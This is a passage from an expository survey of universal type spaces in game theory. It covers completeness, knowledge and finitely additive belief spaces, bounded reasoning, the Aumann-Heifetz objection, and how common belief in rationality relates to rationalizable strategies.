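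In Heifetz and Samet's setting, a space that is universal in their sense is also non-redundant and complete. It is non-redundant because its types are hierarchies. To see why it is complete, suppose we add to T* a new type with any belief about states and the other player's types in T*. The enlarged type space must have a belief-preserving map into T*. This map leaves the original types unchanged, so it sends the new type to a type in T* that holds that same belief.

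Neither of the other two properties makes a type space universal. The two-signal table has no redundant types, but it omits almost every belief. A complete type space can have many redundant types. Suppose Θ is Polish and we label each player's types with the numbers from 0 to 1. We can match each distribution over states and types to its own number up to one half, and then match them all again to the numbers above one half. The resulting type space is complete, but each belief belongs to two types.

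This space is not universal. In the version of the two-signal table with an expert to whom player 2 assigns probability zero, we can send the expert to either of two types with the same belief without affecting what anyone else believes. The table therefore has either no belief-preserving map into the space or more than one.

Completeness has a practical advantage, which is that an analyst can check it by looking at the type space alone. Friedenberg (2010), in *When do type structures contain all hierarchies of beliefs?*, asks whether a test of this kind can guarantee that a type space contains every hierarchy. De Vito (2023), in *Complete conditional type structures*, states her conditions and extends her main result to conditional beliefs, which a later section discusses. They are:

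- If a type space is complete and its sets are Souslin, meaning that they are continuous images of Polish spaces, then it contains all beliefs of every finite order.
- If it is complete, its type sets are compact and beliefs vary continuously with types, then it contains all hierarchies.

Completeness implies that every first-order belief is held by some type. A second-order belief is a distribution over states and the other player's first-order beliefs. To find a type that holds it, we replace each of these first-order beliefs with a type that has it. This gives a distribution over states and types, which some type holds because the space is complete. The Souslin condition ensures that we can make these replacements while keeping the probabilities well defined. The same argument works for each higher order.

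One type may then match a hierarchy at the first 10 orders and another at the first 100, while no type matches it at every order. The set of types that match the first k orders shrinks as k grows. Compactness and continuity guarantee that at least one type belongs to all these sets. Without such conditions, a shrinking sequence of non-empty sets can have no element in common, as Andersen and Jessen's example shows.

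The conditions also affect whether players can be rational and have a common belief in rationality. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, describe a finite game and a complete type space in which this is impossible. An analyst who wants a type space rich enough for this kind of reasoning therefore has to check more than completeness.

### Knowledge that keeps growing

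Economists often model what players know without using probabilities. In a knowledge space, each player's information divides the states of the world into groups. The player can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in the group is true. She knows an event if it holds in every state in that group.

Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, proved that there is no universal knowledge space if there are at least two players and two states of nature. In their example, somebody tosses a coin, and each player has a record that lists whether she is "sober" or "drunk" at each stage:

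- At stage 0, a sober player knows how the coin landed.
- At stage 1, a sober player knows whether the other player was sober at stage 0, and so whether he knows how the coin landed.
- At each later finite stage, a sober player knows whether the other was sober at the stage before.

A drunk player does not know the fact in question. Each player may alternate between sober and drunk but must eventually stay drunk for all the remaining finite stages. If player 2 is sober, drunk, sober, and then drunk from stage 3 onwards, his final drunk spell begins at an odd-numbered stage.

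Suppose player 1 is drunk from stage 10 onwards. She cannot tell what happens to player 2 after that, so she doesn't know at any finite stage whether his final spell, which might begin much later, starts at an even or an odd stage. Heifetz and Samet therefore add a stage after all the finite ones, where a sober player knows whether the other's final spell began at an even or an odd stage. Two situations can now match at every finite order of knowledge and still differ in whether player 1 knows this new fact.

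At the next stage, a player may or may not know whether the other knows it. Another infinite run of stages follows, then another question about even and odd, and so on without end. The stages are numbered by ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The rank of a knowledge space is the number of stages needed to describe everything the players know about the coin and each other's knowledge. Heifetz and Samet construct a space of every rank and prove that no knowledge-preserving map goes from a space to one of lower rank. Any candidate for a universal space has some rank, so a space of higher rank cannot map into it.

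This cannot happen with countably additive probabilities, because they are continuous. For example, the probability that player 2 is sober at stage 0 and drunk at every later finite stage is the limit, as k grows, of the probability that he is sober at stage 0 and drunk from stage 1 to stage k. Player 1's finite-order beliefs determine each of these probabilities, and therefore the limit. Adding up the probabilities of all the records whose final spell starts at an even stage gives the probability of "even". Her finite-order beliefs therefore determine this probability too, without the new stage that the knowledge model needed.

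One way to restore existence is to weaken the definition of universality. Roy and Pacuit define it relative to a language whose sentences are all finite, and find that universal knowledge structures then exist. Such a language cannot express the new fact about even and odd stages, so the structure does not have to distinguish players who differ only in whether they know it.

Another way is to restrict what players can know about. Heifetz and Samet allow knowledge of any set of states of the world, but Meier's *Universal knowledge-belief structures* (2008), which models both knowledge and probabilities, limits knowledge to measurable events. Satoshi Fukuda's *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces* (2024) covers beliefs without numerical probabilities, including knowledge. A universal space exists in that setting once the modeller has fixed how many events players can combine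 into a new one.

### Finitely additive beliefs

Probabilities can have the same problem as knowledge if they are not countably additive. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, which economists often use to justify describing beliefs as probabilities, imply only finite additivity. This means that the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities, but the same rule need not hold for an infinite list of such events.

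For example, suppose a player is unsure about a whole number and assigns probability zero to each particular number. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probabilities would sum to zero instead of one, but finite additivity allows it. She then assigns probability zero to every finite set of numbers, but her probability that the number is even could still be anything from 0 to 1.

Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, adapts the example of the sober and drunk players to finitely additive beliefs. He shows that no universal type space exists if every set of states must be an event and there are at least two players and at least two states of nature. The result holds even if a type space may have more than one belief-preserving map into the supposed universal space.

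Meier also shows that a universal space is possible if type spaces are restricted. For a chosen infinite size κ, combining fewer than κ events with "and" must always give another event. If κ is the smallest infinite size, this only has to hold for finitely many events. If κ is the next size up, it must hold for any countable number of them, as in ordinary probability theory. The type spaces that meet this requirement have a universal space whenever κ is regular, a technical condition that both these sizes satisfy. Meier constructs it by collecting descriptions from type spaces, much as Heifetz and Samet do, but allows infinitely long descriptions when κ is large enough.

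Whatever κ the modeller picks, a larger one can distinguish types that have the same description under the first.

### Players who stop reasoning

A real player might think about the state and her opponent's beliefs about it, but no further. Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, models such players by limiting which of the opponent's types they can tell apart. A player who stops at the second order can distinguish two of the opponent's types if their first-order beliefs differ, but not if only their higher-order beliefs differ.

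Kets proves that every hierarchy in her framework, of finite or infinite depth, belongs to some type. She also proves that no single type space contains every other as a belief-closed subspace. In the standard settings with ordinary types, every hierarchy also belongs to some type, but such a space does exist.

In her example, Ann and Bob face two possible states. Ann has two types, each certain of a different state, and neither reasons about Bob's beliefs. Bob also has two types, each certain of a different state and certain that Ann is right about it, so neither of his types thinks that Ann is wrong.

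Suppose an analyst adds some types of Bob that do think Ann is wrong. If Ann reasoned to infinite depth, she could assign these new types probability zero, and the original type space would be a belief-closed subspace of the larger one. But Ann cannot tell Bob's types apart, because that would require thinking about his beliefs. She can only assign probability one to the set of all his types, which now includes the new ones, so the original type space is not a belief-closed subspace of the larger one.

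One could object that Ann has the same explicit beliefs in both type spaces, since she never thinks about what Bob believes, and that the original type space only reflects a restriction the analyst imposed. Kets responds that the difference can affect behaviour. In some games, a type and its counterpart in a larger type space have different rationalizable actions, meaning the actions left after repeatedly removing those that are not best replies to any belief about the remaining actions. She concludes that an analyst who wants to study such behaviour in every possible situation has to consider all type spaces.

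In the larger type space by Heifetz and Kets, mentioned earlier, players with finite depth must think that others are less sophisticated than themselves. Kets drops this requirement.

### What counts as a possible belief

A universal type space contains all possible beliefs only for a particular notion of belief. The space T from the previous section leaves out some players who satisfy Savage's axioms, as well as any player whose beliefs stop at the third order.

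This affects what a robustness result can establish. Ganguli and Heifetz say that such results are most relevant when they hold in a universal space, because it allows for every possible change in the players' beliefs. But it allows only for changes within one notion of belief. A prediction that survives all of them in T might still fail if players suspect that others reason only to a finite depth. *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2013) studies this possibility in global games.

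## What Aumann and Heifetz objected to

Aumann and Heifetz (2002) construct universal models of belief themselves in *Incomplete information*, a 22-page chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory with Economic Applications*. The objection that such a model gives no insight by itself comes from a second-hand report of their view, so the wording may not be theirs. It does not appear in the chapter's abstract, which is the same as that of the working paper *Incomplete Information* (2001). The abstract lists two equivalent ways of modelling beliefs about beliefs, followed by canonical and universal systems, common knowledge and common priors. The chapter's last two sections relate this material to Bayesian games and their applications, and to interactive epistemology, the logic of what agents know about each other's knowledge.

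The objection could mean that nothing about play follows from the universal space alone, that the space is too large to compute with, or that applied work would lose nothing without it. These are all reconstructions, and nothing in the abstract supports one over the others. Aumann and Heifetz probably did not think universal systems worthless, since they took the trouble to build them. The main reply to the objection depends on the difference between their two ways of modelling beliefs.

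### States and sentences

Aumann and Heifetz call the two approaches semantic and syntactic. In the semantic approach, a modeller starts with a set of states of the world, each of which specifies the state of nature and every player's beliefs. An event is a set of these states. The two-signal example has eight states of the world, and player 1 is type h in four of them. Those four states are the event that player 1 assigns state 1 a probability of at least 0.8. Player 2 can have beliefs about this event, as about any other, and a player 2 of type h assigns it a probability of 0.68.

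In the syntactic approach, the modeller starts with sentences such as "the state of nature is 1", which we can call x. We can combine sentences with "not" and "and", and from any sentence f we can form the sentence "player i assigns f a probability of at least α". Applying this second rule twice, starting from x, gives sentences such as "player 2 assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to player 1 assigning x a probability of at least 0.8". Axioms and rules of inference determine which sentences follow from which, and the modeller never has to list any states.

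The two approaches are connected because every sentence is either true or false in each state of the world. The long sentence above is true in the four states where player 2 is type h and false in the other four. The approaches are usually called equivalent in the sense that, with suitable axioms, one can prove exactly the sentences that are true at every state of every semantic model.

Semantic models are easier to work with, but they can include assumptions that the modeller never meant to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a simple example. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. The obvious model has four states, one for each pair of choices, and each player knows only his or her own choice. In all four states, Ann knows that Bob does not know what she chose. This may well be false, since Ann might suspect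 that Bob has found out. To allow for that, the modeller has to add a fifth state in which Ann chooses up, Bob chooses left, and Bob knows Ann's choice. In the syntactic approach, the modeller would have had to write down "Ann knows that Bob does not know" as an assumption, and would probably have noticed it.

### Turning sentences into states

A modeller can also build the states from the sentences. Suppose a list contains, for each sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. If the list describes a possible situation, it can serve as a state of the world. We can then read the players' beliefs at that state from the list. Player 1's probability for f is the largest α for which the list includes "player 1 assigns f a probability of at least α".

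Logicians call this kind of model canonical. Aumann constructed one for knowledge in the first part of a 1999 work and extended it to probabilities in the second part.

With probabilities, a list of sentences can be consistent in every finite part and still describe no possible player. Suppose a list says that player 1 assigns x a probability of at least 0.4, at least 0.49, at least 0.499 and so on, but less than 0.5. A probability just below 0.5 can satisfy any finite number of these sentences. No probability satisfies all of them, because a number at least as large as every term in a sequence that approaches 0.5 must itself be at least 0.5.

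One solution is to admit only lists that are true at some state of some semantic model. Another is to allow rules of inference with infinitely many premises, so that the sequence of sentences above implies "at least 0.5" and the list becomes contradictory. Either way, every state of every other model has a list in the canonical model. Mapping each state to its list preserves the players' beliefs, so the canonical model is universal. Heifetz and Samet's space T* is much the same, with belief hierarchies in place of lists.

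The language needs only countably many sentences if there are countably many basic facts and α is always rational. A state is then an infinite sequence of answers to yes-or-no questions. The universal model contains every consistent sequence but does not specify which one is correct.

### Nothing follows without an assumption about play

The universal space alone implies nothing about what players do. In the investment game, for example, the construction of T allows any player to invest, no matter what probability she assigns to state 1.

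Now suppose that players maximise their expected payoffs. With the payoffs given earlier, a player invests only if she assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to the event that the state is 1 and the other player invests. She therefore stays out if she assigns state 1 a probability below 0.6, but may invest if she assigns it 0.9.

If we also assume that she is certain the other player maximises his expected payoff, she must take his beliefs into account. She invests only if she assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to the event that the state is 1 and he assigns state 1 a probability of at least 0.6. If she is certain that he assigns state 1 a probability of 0.5, she stays out even though she assigns it 0.9 herself. Each further assumption of this kind uses one more order of belief. All of the predictions come from the assumptions, and T only provides the players they apply to.

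This is a weak criticism, however, because it applies to any general framework. Probability theory does not imply that a particular coin is fair, and this is not a flaw in the theory. Game theorists who study the players' reasoning acknowledge that they need further assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a game as played in a particular context, which includes the players' beliefs about each other, and a recommendation that is right in one context may be wrong in another.

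Robustness results, such as a proof that a voting rule works whatever the voters believe about each other, benefit from how little the universal type space T implies, because any assumption that narrowed T would weaken the results. The objection is therefore right about predictions but does not count against these results.

### The space is too large to compute with

Even second-order beliefs are distributions over a continuum, and rounding does not help much. Suppose there are two states of nature and players only use probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. The number of possible beliefs is then finite at each order:

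| Order | What the belief is about | Number of possible beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 states | 11 |
| Second | 22 combinations of a state and the other's first-order belief | 44,352,165 |
| Third | 88,704,330 combinations of a state and the other's second-order belief | about 8 × 10⁷² |

The last column gives the number of ways to divide probability, in units of one tenth, among the possibilities in the middle column. No computer could list the third-order beliefs, and the hierarchies in T have infinitely many orders. By comparison, the entire two-signal type space is a table of eight numbers.

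This rules out finding an equilibrium by working through T one type at a time. Mathematicians can still prove theorems about T, just as they prove theorems about all the real numbers without being able to list them.

The game also reduces what an analyst has to calculate. To decide whether a player could invest under the two assumptions above, we need only one number from her second-order belief: the probability she assigns to the event that the state is 1 and the other player gives that state a probability of at least 0.6. A later section describes a finite alternative to the universal space that uses this reduction systematically for a given game.

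The size of the universal type space is a good reason not to use it for calculation, but game theorists also want it for other purposes, so they shouldn't ignore it altogether because of its size.

### Applied work uses small type spaces

Most applied work starts with a small type space and never mentions the universal one, partly because small type spaces are compact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob is either certain that Ann will choose up or thinks the probability is 75 percent, and Ann considers these two possibilities equally likely. Representing this takes one type for Ann and two for Bob, whereas a model that lists the states of the world needs eight states, with a probability for each player at each one.

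In their study of data pricing, Casaburi and colleagues show how much an analyst can do with very few types. In their model, each player pays a fee to bet on the next toss of a coin they believe is biased. Those who guess correctly share the pot, and everyone gets a refund if nobody does. All the players can see a public record of past tosses, but one of them, the potential seller, has a longer record that the others don't suspect exists.

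We can use their formulas to work out an example with three players. Suppose the public record has 8 tosses, 5 of them heads. A player who sees h heads in r tosses estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(r + 2), which is 0.6 here. In the game as the two less informed players see it, everyone bets on heads with probability 0.8 in equilibrium. The third player also has a record of 10 earlier tosses, 8 of them heads, so her estimate is 14/20 = 0.7. She can predict how the others will bet, and her best reply is to bet on heads for certain. Her expected gain is 6 percent of the fee.

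This example has only two types, informed and uninformed, and both are certain that the other players are uninformed. Casaburi and colleagues compare expected gains like this one before and after a sale to calculate the lowest price the seller would accept for some of her data and the highest price the buyer should pay. The objection that the universal space would add nothing is correct for calculations of this kind.

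But the answer depends heavily on what the uninformed players believe about the seller. If one of them learned that she was certain to bet on heads, and kept his estimate of 0.6, he would expect to lose 2 percent of the fee by betting on heads and gain 8 percent by betting on tails. Without any suspicion he is indifferent between the two, so even a 1 percent suspicion would make him prefer tails if the remaining player continued to bet as before.

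A modeller could add a type with this suspicion and solve the game again, but adding types to a small type space by hand never covers every suspicion, as with the expert in the two-signal example. To check whether a result holds under every suspicion, the analyst has to consider either every type space, as Kets concluded for players who reason only to a limited depth, or a single type space that contains all the others.

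Applied researchers would therefore lose little when solving particular models, but they would lose a convenient way to ask how far the solutions depend on the beliefs the modeller happened to choose.

### Can the players know the model?

The main reply to the objection is that the universal space solves an easily overlooked problem with small type spaces. Lismont and Mongin (1994) describe a continuing debate about what it means to assume that players have common knowledge of the rules of the game, and whether the assumption is necessary. They think the problem is especially important for types in games of incomplete information.

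Aumann asks, "what do the players know about the formalism itself?" A semantic model includes a rule that gives each player's beliefs at each state. He asks whether the players know this rule for each other and, if so, where that knowledge comes from. He answers by constructing the canonical model, in which the list of sentences that defines a state already includes the players' beliefs at that state. A player therefore only has to understand the sentences to know how beliefs depend on the state.

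In a small type space, the same knowledge can be a substantial assumption. Consider two events in the two-signal example:

- Player 1 assigns state 1 a probability of 0.8.
- Player 1 assigns a probability of 0.68 to player 2 assigning state 1 a probability of 0.8.

Both events consist of the four states in which player 1 is type h, so nobody in the model can be certain of one and unsure of the other. Player 2 therefore knows that if player 1's first-order belief is 0.8, her second-order belief must include this 0.68. This is how the table assumes that the accuracy of the signals is common knowledge.

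The events are different in the universal space, which includes, for example, a type who assigns state 1 a probability of 0.8 and is certain that the other player assigns it 0.5. Player 2 can be unsure whether he faces this type or type h, so his doubts about the small model become ordinary uncertainty about the other player's type.

Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, shows how to express assumptions of this kind within a model. He lets players be certain of functions of the state, such as strategies, as well as events. A player is certain of a function if, at every state, she believes that it has the value it really has there. One such function assigns to each state the events a player believes there. Fukuda calls the players commonly certain of the model if they are certain of every player's function.

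He proves that, roughly speaking, a player is certain of her own function if and only if she is introspective, meaning that when she believes something, she believes that she believes it, and when she does not, she believes that she does not. Common certainty of the model, which includes everyone's function, is much more demanding. It holds if and only if, whenever a player believes an event, it is common belief that she believes it. If the players' beliefs are also always true, they must all know exactly the same things.

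That condition fails in almost every interesting case. Suppose Ann sees how a coin lands and Bob does not, and both of them know this. If the coin lands heads, Ann knows that it did, but Bob does not know that she knows it. The players are therefore not commonly certain of the model in Fukuda's sense, even though Bob understands how Ann's knowledge depends on the coin.

Aumann's question is about this understanding, which Fukuda discusses separately. In the coin model, "the coin landed heads" and "Ann knows that it landed heads" are the same set of states. If Bob believes whatever is true at every state, he is certain that the two events coincide. A modeller who wants Bob to wonder whether Ann looked at the coin needs more states. Fukuda notes that a canonical model built from sentences can minimise such coincidences, so that two events are the same only if the analyst explicitly assumes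 they are. This is a more precise version of the claim that the universal space lets analysts do without assumptions of common knowledge.

The reply has limits, because some results do not need the players to be commonly certain of the model. Fukuda proves this for the repeated removal of strictly dominated actions, which are those that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. He assumes that the players

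- believe whatever follows from something they believe;
- believe two things together if they believe each of them;
- never believe both an event and its opposite;
- are certain of their own strategies and of how their own beliefs depend on the state.

If players also have a common belief that everyone is rational, they choose only actions that survive the removal, even if they are wrong or unsure about how other players' beliefs work. Morris quotes Aumann's 1987 remark that the analysis is incoherent unless the players know the model. If this means that players must be certain of one another's beliefs, it is too strong for this result.

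### What a result needs

How much the objection matters depends on the result. In the cases that follow, it helps to ask whether the result needs the universal space, only a rich type space, or neither.

A result needs the universal space, or something equivalent, if it is about the set of all hierarchies as a whole. For example, a claim that some property holds for most hierarchies makes sense only if we have the whole set and a way to compare the sizes of its parts. But we can usually restate a claim about every hierarchy as a claim about every type in every type space. The universal space then makes the claim shorter and perhaps easier to prove. The restatement works only if the property depends on the hierarchy alone, since redundant types may behave differently even though they share a hierarchy.

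For other results, a complete type space may be enough, because they need enough types for the players' reasoning to work but do not need a single space into which every type space fits. Siniscalchi pointed out in 2007 that for some ways of representing beliefs, theorists had complete type spaces but did not know whether they could construct universal ones. He thought the complete ones were enough to work out what follows from assumptions about rationality and belief.

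A result needs neither if its proof works in any type space, however small, as Fukuda's does. A published proof that uses the universal space does not show that the result needs it, because the author may have used it for convenience when a simpler argument would reach the same conclusion.

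## Common belief in rationality and the strategies it allows

An analyst cannot derive predictions from a universal type space without an assumption about how players choose. Theorists usually start by assuming that every player is rational and that the players commonly believe this. Dekel and Siniscalchi treat this assumption as a benchmark, like perfect competition, rather than a description of real people. In a finite game, this assumption allows exactly the strategies that survive a simple process of elimination, provided the type space contains enough types.

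### Rationality as an event

Suppose first that everyone knows the payoffs, so Ann and Bob are unsure only of each other's strategies and beliefs. Strategies then replace states of nature. Each type of Ann has a belief about Bob's strategy and type, and her first-order belief is about his strategy.

A type does not determine a strategy, so we describe each player by a strategy and a type together. A strategy is rational at a type if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff under that type's first-order belief. We can then define a shrinking sequence of sets for each player:

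- R₁ contains the strategy–type pairs in which the strategy is rational at the type.
- R₂ contains the pairs in R₁ whose type is certain that the other player's pair is in R₁.
- In general, Rₘ₊₁ contains the pairs in Rₘ whose type is certain that the other player's pair is in Rₘ.

A pair that belongs to all these sets satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality. Common belief alone would restrict only what the players think, since someone who is certain that everyone is rational can still choose badly. (Games with several moves call for a stronger notion, strong belief, which the next section introduces.)

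We can define the elimination process without using types. We remove every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other player's strategy, then every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other player's remaining strategies, and so on. The survivors are the rationalizable strategies. In a finite game, the same strategies survive if we instead repeatedly remove those that are strictly dominated by a pure or mixed strategy.

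Friedenberg and Keisler use the following game, in which Ann chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and Ann's payoff comes first.

| | L | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Bob always gets 0 from R and at least 1 from L, so the first round of elimination removes R. Ann would choose D only if she thought Bob might choose R, so the second round removes D. U and L are best replies to each other, as are M and C, so all four strategies are rationalizable.

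### Why only rationalizable strategies appear

In any type space, a strategy that belongs to a pair in Rₘ survives m rounds of elimination. For m = 1, the strategy is a best reply to its type's first-order belief, so it survives the first round. If the claim holds for m, then the type in any pair in Rₘ₊₁ is certain that the other player's pair is in Rₘ, and therefore that the other player's strategy has survived m rounds. The pair's strategy is a best reply to that belief, so it survives round m + 1.

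This argument doesn't depend on which types exist, so it works as well in a type space with one type per player as in the universal one.

Dekel and Siniscalchi describe the set of strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality in a given type space. Each strategy in the set is a best reply to some belief that the other player will also choose from the set, and the set contains every other best reply to that belief. Apart from the empty set, Ann and Bob's game has three such sets: U with L, M with C, and all four strategies together. Each is the prediction of some finite type space. An analyst who assumes common belief in rationality but does not know what else the players commonly believe must therefore allow for all four strategies.

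### What a poor type space leaves out

Suppose Ann has only one type, u, and Bob has only one, l. Type u is certain that Bob plays L and is of type l, and type l is certain that Ann plays U and is of type u. Only U and L are consistent with rationality in this type space. M is excluded, even though it is rationalizable, because the type space includes a common belief that Ann will play U and Bob will play L. Rationality does not require this belief, and an analyst who wrote down the two types for convenience may not have meant to assume it.

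Adding a type m of Ann who is certain that Bob plays C does not solve the problem by itself. M is rational for this type, but Bob's only type expects U, and C is not a best reply to U, so Ann would have to think that Bob is irrational. We also need a type c of Bob who is certain that Ann plays M and is of type m. If type m is certain that Bob plays C and is of type c, all four strategies appear.

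The same method works for any finite game. Each rationalizable strategy is a best reply to some belief about the other player's rationalizable strategies. For each such strategy, we create a type named after it that holds this belief and is certain that the other player's type has the same name as his strategy. Every pair of a strategy and the type named after it is then in R₁. Each of these types is also certain that the other player has such a pair, so the pairs are in R₂, R₃ and all later sets. The resulting type space has no more types than the players have strategies.

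Friedenberg and Keisler object to stopping here because we had to work out the rationalizable strategies before we could build this type space, and a game with different payoffs might need another one. They compare this to rigging the assumptions to get the desired conclusion. They want a type space that is chosen without looking at the payoffs and in which the players themselves could arrive at every rationalizable strategy.

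A type's belief hierarchy alone determines whether the type is certain of the other player's rationality, and so on through every order. The universal type space contains the hierarchies of all the types we just constructed, whatever the payoffs, so every rationalizable strategy appears in it.

How much this matters depends on whose point of view the theorem is meant to represent. An outside analyst who does not know the players' beliefs can collect the predictions of all type spaces, including tiny ones, and get exactly the rationalizable strategies. Since Dekel and Siniscalchi treat types only as notation, they think it is meaningless to ask whether a player's hierarchy "resides" in a rich type space or a poor one. For them, one benefit of a rich type space is that it makes the theorem simpler to state.

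### Unknown payoffs and stated restrictions

The theorem extends to games in which payoffs depend on an unknown state of nature. A type has a belief about the state and the other player's strategy and type, and a strategy is rational if it maximises expected payoff given the type's joint belief about the state and the other player's strategy. Each round of elimination allows any joint belief about the state and the other player's surviving strategies, and both proofs work as before.

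But the prediction is often weak. In the earlier investment game, a player may be certain that the state is 1 and that the other player will invest, or she may be certain that the state is 0, so both investing and staying out are rationalizable. An analyst could narrow the prediction by specifying each player's entire hierarchy of beliefs about the state, which leads to interim correlated rationalizability, the subject of a later section. Usually, though, an analyst knows something about the players' beliefs but much less than a whole hierarchy.

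Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, let the analyst specify only what she knows about the first-order beliefs that each player might hold about the state and the other's strategy. These restrictions are denoted Δ. A strategy survives a round of elimination only if it is a best reply to a belief that Δ permits and that gives probability one to what survived the earlier rounds. Strategies that survive every round are Δ-rationalizable.

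For example, suppose two players each decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays 2 if the other player also invests, unless the investor is broke. Each player knows which of three kinds she is, but not which kind the other is:

- A broke player loses money by investing, whatever the other does.
- An exposed player loses 3 if she invests alone, so she invests only if she thinks the other will invest with probability at least 0.6.
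- An insured player loses 1 if she invests alone, so she needs a probability of at least 1/3.

Let Δ require each player to assign a probability of at least 0.5 to the other being broke and at least 0.2 to the other being exposed. The first round eliminates only investment by broke players. Everyone now thinks the other player will invest with probability at most 0.5, so exposed players stay out in the second round. This lowers the maximum for that probability to 0.3, which is less than 1/3, so insured players stay out in the third round.

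The analyst needed only two numbers to show that nobody invests. She did not have to specify exactly how likely each kind is, or what an insured player thinks the other believes about her. Both restrictions matter, however. Without the second, an insured player could think that the other is insured and will invest with probability 0.5, and investing would survive.

For games where players move once and simultaneously, Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that the Δ-rationalizable outcomes are exactly those that can occur in a Bayesian equilibrium of some type space consistent with Δ. They are also exactly the outcomes consistent with rationality, the restrictions Δ, and common belief in both. So in the example, no type space consistent with Δ has an equilibrium in which anyone invests.

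The players must still commonly believe the restrictions. This is a substantial assumption, but the analyst has to state it explicitly. Some restrictions contradict rationality. If Δ required Ann to be certain that Bob will play R in the game above, no strategies would survive, because the first round eliminates R for Bob, leaving Ann with no permitted belief.

### Completeness is not enough

Tan and Werlang stated the theorem for Mertens and Zamir's universal type space in 1988, without a proof. According to Friedenberg and Keisler, later theorists who tried to prove it identified the key property as completeness, which means that there is a type for every possible belief.

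Completeness guarantees the correct set of surviving strategies after any finite number of rounds. The proof proceeds by induction on the rounds, like the earlier argument about finite-order beliefs. We pair each surviving strategy with a suitable type, and completeness ensures that some type has the resulting belief.

But the type we find may depend on m, and common belief in rationality requires one type that works for every m. Friedenberg and Keisler construct a complete type space in which no such type exists. Each type is an infinite sequence of whole numbers (n₀, n₁, n₂, …). The number n₀ determines which strategies are best replies for the type, and n₁ limits how many levels its belief in rationality reaches. If one of Ann's types has U as its only best reply and n₁ = 7, then U paired with this type belongs to R₇ but not to R₈. Since n₁ is always finite, every type's belief in rationality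 stops at some finite level.

No pair belongs to all of the sets R₁, R₂, R₃, …, so no probability distribution can give probability one to every set. The type space is therefore not missing a belief just because no type is certain that the other player belongs to them all. Every belief fails at some round, meaning that it gives that round's set probability less than one, and Friedenberg and Keisler assign it to types whose n₁ matches that round. The remaining numbers n₂, n₃, … provide enough types for all these beliefs.

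They can do this for every finite game in which neither player has a strategy that is a best reply to every belief. The type space is complete and gives the right prediction at every finite round, but no state in it is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality. Like the type space with only u and l, it contains a hidden assumption about beliefs, and its completeness makes that assumption harder to notice.

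The theorem holds again if the type sets are compact and beliefs vary continuously with types. The same two conditions ensure that a complete type space contains every hierarchy. Neither condition is enough by itself. In the counterexample, beliefs are continuous but the type sets are not compact, because n₁ can grow without limit. Friedenberg and Keisler then relabel the types with sequences of zeros and ones, which form a compact set. Beliefs no longer vary continuously under this relabelling, and common belief in rationality is still impossible.

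These conditions are hard to interpret as claims about how people reason, so Friedenberg and Keisler propose another solution. It is enough for a type space to contain every hierarchy that occurs in some finite type space, because the types named after strategies form a finite type space.

The theorem's proof needs a rich type space if one space is to serve for all payoffs, but this condition shows that the space need not be universal or even complete. The type space made up of all the hierarchies that occur in finite type spaces, for example, is not universal, because it omits hierarchies that never settle into a repeating pattern. It is not complete either, because a belief spread over infinitely many of its types cannot come from a finite type space. Yet every rationalizable strategy of every finite game with the given strategies appears in it.

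The universal type space is still a safe choice when the strategy sets are finite, because it is then compact and its belief maps are continuous, which rules out the counterexample. An analyst who uses another complete type space has to check whether the counterexample applies.

Friedenberg and Keisler prove that, without conditions on the type sets, the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot establish that every complete type space with continuous beliefs contains even all second-order beliefs. This matters little for finite games, because the universal type space avoids the problem. In games with infinitely many strategies, however, the universal type space's own predictions can depend on set-theoretic assumptions.

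### Infinitely many strategies

In his December 2025 paper, Zoble uses the universal type space to study games whose strategy sets are Polish spaces, such as the real numbers.

Elimination can now continue after all the finite rounds. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and a player gets 1 if her number ranks above the other's and 0 otherwise. Every odd number ranks above every even number, and within each group larger numbers rank higher. The number 0 never wins, so it is eliminated first, followed by 2, 4 and so on. The number 1 survives every finite round because there are still even numbers for it to beat. Once no even numbers remain, 1 can no longer win and is eliminated, followed by 3, 5 and the other odd numbers.

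This does not affect the proof that only rationalizable strategies appear. A type that is certain of R₁, certain of R₂ and so on is certain of all of them together. Each strategy consistent with common belief in rationality is therefore a best reply to a belief that the other players also use such strategies, so none of them can be the first to be eliminated, even after infinitely many rounds.

The converse is harder. For a finite game, we chose a belief to justify each strategy and named a type after that strategy. With a continuum of strategies, these choices must also form a measurable rule, called a measurable uniformization. Otherwise, the probability that the other player chooses a strategy together with the type named after it may be undefined. Whether a suitable rule exists depends on the payoffs and, for complicated payoffs, on the axioms of set theory.

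| Bounded payoff functions | Strategy sets | Does every rationalizable strategy appear? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | Any Polish spaces | Yes, as Itai Arieli proved in 2010 |
| Limits of sequences of continuous functions | Locally compact Polish spaces | Yes |
| Borel measurable | Any Polish spaces | Yes, with an added axiom of determinacy |
| No restriction | Any Polish spaces | Not always, if the axiom of choice holds |

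The second row gives Zoble's main extension within standard set theory. It covers many payoffs with jumps, such as those of a bidder who wins when her bid exceeds her rival's. Locally compact spaces include the real numbers and any closed interval.

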